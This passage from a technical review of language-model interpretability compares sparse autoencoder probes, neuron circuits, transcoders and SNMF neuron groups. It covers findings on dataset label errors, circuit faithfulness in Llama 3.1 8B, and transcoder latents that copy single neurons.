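Researchers can look up what each latent responds to, an advantage that probe scores don't measure. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues found that one latent reached an AUC of 0.82 and responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space, so a probe could do well by detecting only how a text ended.

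Smith and colleagues found a similar fault in an early version of their harmful-intent data. One of the best latents responded to question marks, which helped it classify the examples because only the harmless ones included questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before comparing the methods. The autoencoder therefore contributed to the dense probe's excellent results, since the probe might have learned the same shortcuts from the original data.

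A known label can also show that a latent's automatic description is wrong. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", which was probably wrong. Another predicted whether a headline dated from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUC of 0.782, but it seemed to respond to strings of numbers, so the probe had probably found an accidental pattern. Someone has to read the examples to tell whether a mismatch comes from a wrong description or an accidental pattern.

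The most striking case was CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent appeared to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it conflicted with the labels did look ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues used three language models to classify 1,000 sentences and took the majority vote as correct. By this standard, 25% of the labels were wrong.

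On the mislabelled sentences, the latent classified grammaticality much more accurately than logistic regression trained on the original labels. But the two had about the same accuracy over all sentences, so the latent must have been worse on the correctly labelled ones. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a latent that is 20 percentage points more accurate on those sentences has to be about 7 points less accurate on the rest. The latent was still useful for finding suspicious labels.

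In both the punctuation and grammar cases, the researchers later got the same insight from ordinary logistic regression. For punctuation, they ran the classifier on 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it was most active on punctuation. For grammar, they read the CoLA sentences on which the classifier and the labels disagreed.

These baselines show that an autoencoder wasn't necessary. However, the researchers tried them after learning from the latents what to look for, so the baselines don't establish that someone starting with logistic regression would have noticed the same faults. Kantamneni and Engels also point out that the baseline might miss an accidental pattern that was only the second or third most important, since it combines everything into one direction. They found the latents considerably easier to use because public websites already show what each one responds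 to.

### Detection and discovery

A reader commenting on the *Takeaways* post argued that even a perfect autoencoder might do worse in these comparisons. The model might represent a task's concept in a different layer from the one tested, or in no layer at all. A dense probe could still combine many weakly related features, while a sparse probe would have too few. The concept might also be a combination of many features, some of which a sparse probe would have to leave out.

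To illustrate the last point, suppose a label depends on whether the sum of 50 independent, equally important features is positive. Even with a perfect dictionary, a probe on 16 of them would be right only about 69% of the time, whereas a dense linear probe with enough data could be right every time. This is a good objection to conclusions drawn from one or 16 latents, but it is weaker against probes with 128 latents, which could include all 50 features. The choice of layer does favour the baselines. Someone replying in the same discussion conceded this but doubted that it made much difference.

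More fundamentally, the reader objected that autoencoders are mainly for discovering unlabelled concepts, and that losing to supervised probes on labelled tasks is weak evidence of how well they do this. The reply was that the results do matter little to someone who wants only to discover features, but are bad news for anyone who hoped autoencoders would be more broadly useful.

The distinction seems logically right, but it doesn't by itself show that autoencoders are good at discovery. The dataset faults are the closest thing to evidence in these studies, since nobody had labelled the examples for punctuation or questions. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about exploratory debugging for the same reason, and they mention early signs of promise in auditing models and generating hypotheses about labelled text. A convincing test would compare how quickly researchers find unknown problems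 with and without an autoencoder. Kantamneni and Engels suggest such a benchmark, with a time limit.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether newer autoencoders make better probes. They compared eight designs, from the original ReLU version of 2023 to the Matryoshka version of December 2024, using 16 latents on Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs tended to score slightly higher, but the trend wasn't statistically significant, even though reconstruction had improved a good deal over the same period.

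Chanin's audit suggests being cautious about interpreting this as a lack of progress. Even with 113 datasets, a different Matryoshka variant scored best with 16-latent probes for each of three training seeds, so these probes could easily miss a small improvement. They would have been much less likely to miss an improvement large enough to make latents competitive with dense probes on most tasks.

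## Choosing between neurons, neuron groups, autoencoders and transcoders

The choice of unit also matters when researchers look for a circuit, a small set of units that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. Recent work has mostly built circuits from the latents of sparse dictionaries because researchers assumed that neurons were too polysemantic. Arora and colleagues challenge this assumption, claiming that a circuit of MLP neurons can be as small as one of autoencoder latents. Using neurons also avoids training a dictionary and introduces no reconstruction error.

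### How few neurons a circuit needs

The main test was subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The measure $m$ is the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues fix every unit outside it at its average activation and calculate

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

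where $m_{\text{full}}$ comes from the intact model and $m_{\text{none}}$ from the model with every unit fixed. A perfect circuit scores 1. They then do the reverse, fixing the circuit and leaving the other units free. The result, which they call completeness, should be 0. Suppose $m$ is 4 in the intact model and 0 with every unit fixed. If the circuit alone gives 3.6 and the other units alone give 0.2, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.05.

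Nobody can try every possible circuit, so they rank the units by estimated effect and keep the top ones. The estimate for a unit $v$ compares the original sentence $x$ with a counterpart $x'$ whose subject has the opposite number:

$$\text{score}_v = \left(v(x) - v(x')\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

The first factor is the change in the unit's activation. The second is the gradient, which measures how strongly $m$ responds to a small change in that activation. The gradient can be misleading when the actual change is large. A common remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. Arora and colleagues used ten points, each requiring a separate backward pass.

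A newer method, RelP, needs only one backward pass. It computes the gradient as if the model's nonlinear operations were linear around the current input. For a SwiGLU neuron with gate projection $z$, it treats the factor $1/(1+e^{-z})$ as a constant and halves the gradient through the product of the gate and up projections. If the gate projection is 3 and the up projection is 2, the activation is 5.7. Multiplying each projection by its ordinary gradient gives 6.5 and 5.7, a total of 12.2, which is more than twice the activation. RelP assigns half of the activation to each projection, so the total is 5.7. RelP affects only the ranking, and the faithfulness test uses the original model.

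Arora and colleagues compared the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B with public autoencoders from the Llama Scope collection. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder latents. With RelP, they were no longer larger, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The model has 458,752 neurons, and the number of distinct neurons in the circuit may be below 200 because the researchers counted a neuron separately at each token position. Neurons also did well when the researchers ranked them without the counterpart sentences, which matters because most real behaviour has no clear counterpart.

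The comparison favours the autoencoders in one way, because their reconstruction error can count as a single unit in a circuit, however much information it carries. On the other hand, the switch to RelP helped neurons much more than it helped latents. A poor ranking makes any circuit look larger than necessary, so a better ranking for latents might reopen the gap. Agreement is also a simple task, and the sentences follow four fixed templates. The result is good evidence that researchers should include neurons as a baseline, but it doesn't show that neurons are as good as latents for every behaviour.

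### Reading a neuron circuit

A circuit can be small compared with the model and still be too big to understand. When Arora and colleagues also looked at the connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness.

Arora and colleagues had more success with a two-step question, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had traced how a different model answers it, using cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several later layers. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high scores. They picked out 23 with particularly meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas, one for saying a capital and one for saying "Austin". These matched the groups Lindsey and colleagues had found.

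Multiplying each group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer in the expected way for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. The constant for each group was chosen from a range of −4 to 4, so the test shows what a group can do when its activations are changed a lot, but is weaker evidence of what it normally contributes. A test of one neuron in layer 23 is more convincing because the neuron's activation stayed between zero and twice its normal value. Changing it within that range still switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

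An explanation that uses 23 hand-picked neurons and omits the remaining 234 could be correct and still leave out much of what the model does. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for better ways to group and describe neurons.

### Whether the same circuit recurs

A circuit is more useful if it recurs across examples of a task and contributes little to other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested both properties in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks included addition, multiple-choice science questions and working out which of two people receives an object.

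For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the units and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit $S$ consists of the units that appear in at least half of these per-example circuits $C_i$. Consistency is the average share of a per-example circuit that $S$ covers:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To measure specificity, they set a circuit's units to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy on its own task. They then subtracted the average drop on that task when they removed the other tasks' circuits. They also built circuits from whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and, for Gemma-2-2B, from autoencoder latents. The Gemma results below use a version of integrated gradients, and the last column is a percentage of the model's original accuracy.

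| Unit in Gemma-2-2B | Average reuse | Average size of a task's circuit | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole components | At least 91% on every task | Not compared | −0.2 |
| MLP neurons | 9.4% | 2,242 | 29.7 |
| Autoencoder latents | 17.3% | 226 | 28.3 |

Whole components recur, but removing one task's circuit hurts an unrelated task just as much. Neurons and latents have the opposite problem. The other four models showed the same contrast between components and neurons. Latents are reused more than neurons mostly because of addition, where reuse was 41% for latents and 4% for neurons. Without addition, the averages are about 13% for latents and 10% for neurons.

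Latents seem to do the same job as neurons with a tenth as many units, and much of that difference comes from how the units were selected. The top 10% of neurons is about 24,000 units. For latents, Li and Subramani took the top 10% of those with a nonzero score on the example, or 1,070 to 3,110 units, so the per-example circuits were already 8 to 22 times smaller. The latents also come from the residual stream, so they can represent what attention has computed, which MLP neurons can't do directly.

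The low reuse of neurons also needs careful interpretation, because a few hundred important neurons could recur reliably without raising the average much. Among 24,000 neurons, many presumably have tiny effects, and their ranking could easily change from one example to the next. Li and Subramani found low reuse at every circuit size, but even their smallest size, 1%, keeps about 2,400 neurons in this model, 12 times as many as Arora and colleagues needed for agreement in a larger model.

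A circuit made of latents shared across examples can leave out the latents that the answer depends on. In the task about who receives an object, removing the 256 latents that recurred across examples from Gemma-2-2B left accuracy at 100%, while removing each example's own top latents greatly lowered the probability of the right name. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, and that the latents that pick out the name differ between examples.

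The method used to rank neurons also matters a good deal. Integrated gradients and RelP produced different neuron circuits for the same model and task. On average, only 16% of the neurons in either circuit were in both. Anyone who publishes a neuron circuit should probably check it with a second method.

### What a transcoder learns

Autoencoders describe a vector, whereas transcoders describe what a layer does to it. A transcoder reads the MLP input $x$ and learns to predict the MLP output $y$:

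$$c = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{y} = W_d c + b_d$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|y - \hat{y}\|_2^2 + \text{a penalty on active latents}$$

An autoencoder at the MLP output has nearly the same form as a transcoder, but its encoder takes the output $y$ as input. Its latents can show that the layer's output contains something about the Eiffel Tower, but not which input features caused it. To find those, the researcher has to trace back through the neurons and their nonlinearities. A transcoder latent has an encoder direction in the MLP's input space and a decoder direction in its output space. The researcher can take the dot product of the encoder direction with the directions of earlier features to get a fixed list of what raises or lowers the latent. This also works in gated layers, because the transcoder replaces the product of two projections with one weighted sum and a threshold.

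However, a transcoder may compute its output differently from the model. In the earlier example, a neuron responds to "Eiffel Tower" and "prime factors", with "Eiffel" contributing 0.9, "prime" contributing 1.0 and a constant of −1.2. A transcoder could represent this neuron with two latents, one for each phrase, each with its own constant of −1.2 and the neuron's output direction. Each phrase then produces an activation of 0.5, as it does in the neuron. But when "Eiffel" occurs with "prime", the neuron's activation is 0.7, while both latents stay at zero because their inputs are negative (0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3 and 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2).

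If that combination never occurs in the training text, the training loss does not penalize the transcoder for getting it wrong. The two latents are easier to understand than the neuron partly because they omit its false positive. This omission is fine for describing the model's behavior on ordinary text, but risky for predicting its behavior on unusual text.

In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda introduced transcoders for tracing circuits. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Paulo and colleagues found in 2025 that transcoder latents scored higher on automatic interpretation than autoencoder latents, which scored higher than neurons. Also in 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders reproduced both the MLP output and the model's predictions better than sparse sets of neurons did. The interpretation scores show that transcoder latents are easier to describe,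 but not that the MLP computes its output the way the transcoder does.

### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, from October 2026, finds that many transcoder latents are close copies of single neurons. To make this comparison in gated models, the researchers first had to give each neuron a single input direction. When the gate projection is strongly positive, the activation is close to the product of the two projections, which we can rewrite as

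$$(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x) = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[\left((u+g)\cdot x\right)^2 - \left((u-g)\cdot x\right)^2\right]$$

A large positive activation therefore requires a large projection on $u+g$, and a large negative one requires a large projection on $u-g$. The researchers treat the two signs as separate units, with $u+g$ and $u-g$ as their respective input directions. For each token, they keep only the 50 or so most active units in the layer and set the rest to zero. Treated this way, the MLP is a narrow transcoder that needs no training.

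A transcoder latent counts as a match if its encoder and decoder directions both have a high cosine similarity with those of the same neuron. The cutoff was usually 0.6 or 0.7, because the latents above it formed a visibly separate cluster. Similarities this high would not arise by chance.

The researchers examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Latents that matched a neuron were rare in early layers. In the late layers of many models, they made up a minority of the dictionary but around half or more of all latent activations, because they were over ten times as active as the other latents. In the Gemma 3 family, their share of late-layer activations rose from 58% in the smallest model to 83% in the largest. Matched latents also behaved like their neurons. In one layer, the neuron's activation predicted whether the latent was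 active with a median AUC of at least 0.977, although the latent was active only about a third as often as the neuron.

Matched latents were also more stable across random seeds. The researchers trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with different seeds and counted the latents whose encoder and decoder both had a close counterpart in the other run.

| Latents in the transcoder | Latents found in both runs | Of these, latents that match a neuron |
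|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Making the transcoder about 30 times wider only doubled the number of stable latents. Even the widest transcoder had about as many stable latents as the layer has neurons, counting each neuron twice, once per sign (20,480). The unstable latents are a poor basis for claims about the model, though they may still be meaningful, because two runs might divide the same feature in different ways.

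Another test compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes how each output coordinate responds to a small change in each input coordinate, so the two should be similar if the transcoder computes its output as the MLP does. In the same layer, the similarity was about 0.3 for a whole public transcoder, roughly the same for its matched latents alone, and about 0.05 for the remaining latents. The matched latents therefore account for nearly all the agreement, but even the whole transcoder's Jacobian is not very similar to the MLP's.

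The share of matches depends on the transcoder. In the TopK transcoders trained for the seed test, matched latents produced only 13–25% of activations, far less than in the late layers of Google's public Gemma transcoders. Initialisation matters even more. When the researchers initialised the encoder with the neurons' directions, 92% of latents ended up with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% from a random initialisation, and both versions reached the same loss. The loss therefore hardly determines whether latents align with neurons, and a low share of matches could reflect the initialisation as much as the model.

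Neurons also preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, once the researchers kept only the most active neurons and multiplied their combined output by one learned matrix. The neurons did this despite reproducing the MLP output much less accurately, so the researchers infer that part of what transcoders learn is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. But they trained the matrix partly to match the model's predictions, while transcoders normally learn only to match the MLP output. A fair comparison would give both the same tuning.

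Transcoders were clearly better at representing specific phrases. In a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, the text that most activated each selected unit contained the right phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder latents and almost none of the neurons. The best single neurons could tell the phrases from the negative examples, with an average AUC of 0.988, but they responded more strongly to something else, as Gurnee and colleagues' compound-word neurons did. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with far more neurons, the most activating text contained the right phrase for 20.1% of the selected neurons.

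A case study suggests how transcoders can help with polysemanticity. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 and has no neuron just for red. Some transcoder latents combine two to four neurons and respond only to the colour. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents at their highest activations, but clearly harder over the full range, which includes weak activations.

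### Groups of neurons from matrix factorisation

If a concept depends on several neurons, a researcher can look for the group directly. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, do this with semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF). They record the neuron activations on $n$ tokens as the columns of a matrix $A$ and look for two smaller matrices such that

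$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

Each of the $k$ columns of $Z$ is a group, with a weight for every neuron. Each column of $Y$ gives the strength of every group on one token. Strengths can't be negative, so the method can only add groups together. The weights in $Z$ can be negative, as the activations of gated neurons often are. The algorithm starts from random values and repeats three steps:

1. Hold $Y$ fixed and find the best $Z$ by least squares: $Z \leftarrow AY^\top(YY^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$, where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable.
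2. In each column of $Z$, keep the largest 1% of weights by absolute value and set the others to zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, this leaves about 143 of 14,336 neurons in a group.
3. Hold $Z$ fixed and multiply every entry of $Y$ by a correction:

$$Y \leftarrow Y \odot \sqrt{\frac{[Z^\top A]_+ + [Z^\top Z]_-\,Y}{[Z^\top A]_- + [Z^\top Z]_+\,Y}}$$

Here $[\cdot]_+$ keeps the positive entries of a matrix, and $[\cdot]_-$ keeps the absolute values of the negative ones. An entry of $Y$ grows if the group accounts for activations that the current reconstruction misses, and shrinks if the group is already too strong. The correction factor is never negative, so $Y$ stays nonnegative.

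The researcher can see what a group responds to by reading the tokens with the highest values in its row of $Y$. The group's effect on the residual stream is $W_{\text{out}}z$, where $z$ is the group's column of $Z$.

The number of neuron groups affects what each group represents. Suppose three neurons have activations of (3, 2, 0) on "Monday" and (3, 0, 2) on "Tuesday". Two groups can reproduce these activations exactly, with one group for each day. Three groups can also reproduce them exactly, with one group for the shared part, (3, 0, 0), and one for each day's remaining part, (0, 2, 0) or (0, 0, 2).

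Shafran and colleagues found such a shared part in GPT-2. Amplifying the neurons common to all the weekday groups raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons found only in Sunday's group raised the score of "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered the scores of the other six days. They suggest that feature splitting in autoencoders may reflect this way of combining neurons and need not be an artefact of training. The weekday result supports that reading, but it covers only one very orderly family of concepts.

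For a broader test, they amplified each group while the model continued the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini scored the text from 0 to 2 on fluency and on how well it expressed the group's concept. They kept each group's best result over seven strengths and both signs. On this measure, SNMF beat autoencoders in every layer tested. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept. But the effects were modest. In Llama, the combined score averaged 0.10 in the first layer and peaked at 0.45 in layer 23.

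The comparison with autoencoders is limited because neither set of baselines included a well-trained autoencoder for neuron activations. SNMF learned from 200 sentences that GPT-4o-mini wrote as clear examples of 20 concepts. The first set of autoencoders had only 100 latents each and trained on the same sentences. Shafran and colleagues report that many of these had either dead latents or latents active on too much text. The second set consisted of large public autoencoders, but these describe the MLP output and learned from ordinary text. The result therefore mainly shows that SNMF works well with very little data.

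Nobody knows yet whether the neuron-group method works at scale. The benchmarks used at most 400 groups, and adding more sometimes made the groups worse at detecting their concepts. Memory could also become a problem, because $Y$ stores a number for every group on every token. With 16,000 groups and a billion tokens, that is 16 trillion numbers. An autoencoder avoids this by computing its latents from each activation vector as needed.

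### Matching the unit to the task

Neurons are the sensible place to start in the later layers of a gated model, because they need no extra training and describe the layer exactly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* recommends treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units and keeping about 64 units per token. A dictionary is more likely to help if the task concerns early layers or very specific phrases. A researcher who uses a transcoder should check which latents match neurons and which reappear when it is trained with another seed before basing an explanation on them.

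In large models, the choice may depend on how much compute is available. A transcoder with 262,144 latents for one layer of Gemma 3 4B has about 1.3 billion weights, compared with 79 million in the MLP it replaces. Narrower transcoders need less compute, but the same paper advises against an expansion factor below four. It says this practically rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models, which already have very many neurons.

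Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights, rather than its activations, into parts that add up to the original weights. Only a few of these parts are needed on any one input. The method is too new to compare its parts with the other units here.

| Unit | What it needs | What it recovers | How it fails | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | No labels, training or extra memory | The layer's exact computation | Many are polysemantic, especially when weakly active, and circuits are too large to read | About 200 neurons account for verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B (Arora and colleagues) |
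| Neurons selected by a sparse probe | A labelled dataset and a quick regression; little memory | Where a known feature is concentrated | The model may not use the neurons, or they may respond to other things | Removing a context neuron raises the loss mainly in its own context (Gurnee and colleagues) |
| Neuron groups from SNMF | No labels; a short fit, but memory grows with groups times tokens | Neurons that work together, and what they write | Groups depend on the chosen text, and nobody has tested thousands of them | Shared and specific neurons for weekdays (Shafran and colleagues) |
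| Autoencoder latents | No labels; millions to billions of activation vectors and a large dictionary for each site | Features nobody labelled, including those spread over many neurons | Splitting, absorption, reconstruction error and disagreement between seeds | A latent for Arabic script that no single neuron matches (Bricken and colleagues) |
| Transcoder latents | No labels; paired MLP inputs and outputs, and a large dictionary for each layer | Simple rules from the MLP input to its output, including for specific phrases | Latents that don't match a neuron are less stable and agree poorly with the MLP's computation | Most latents selected for two-word phrases respond most strongly to the right phrase (*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*) |
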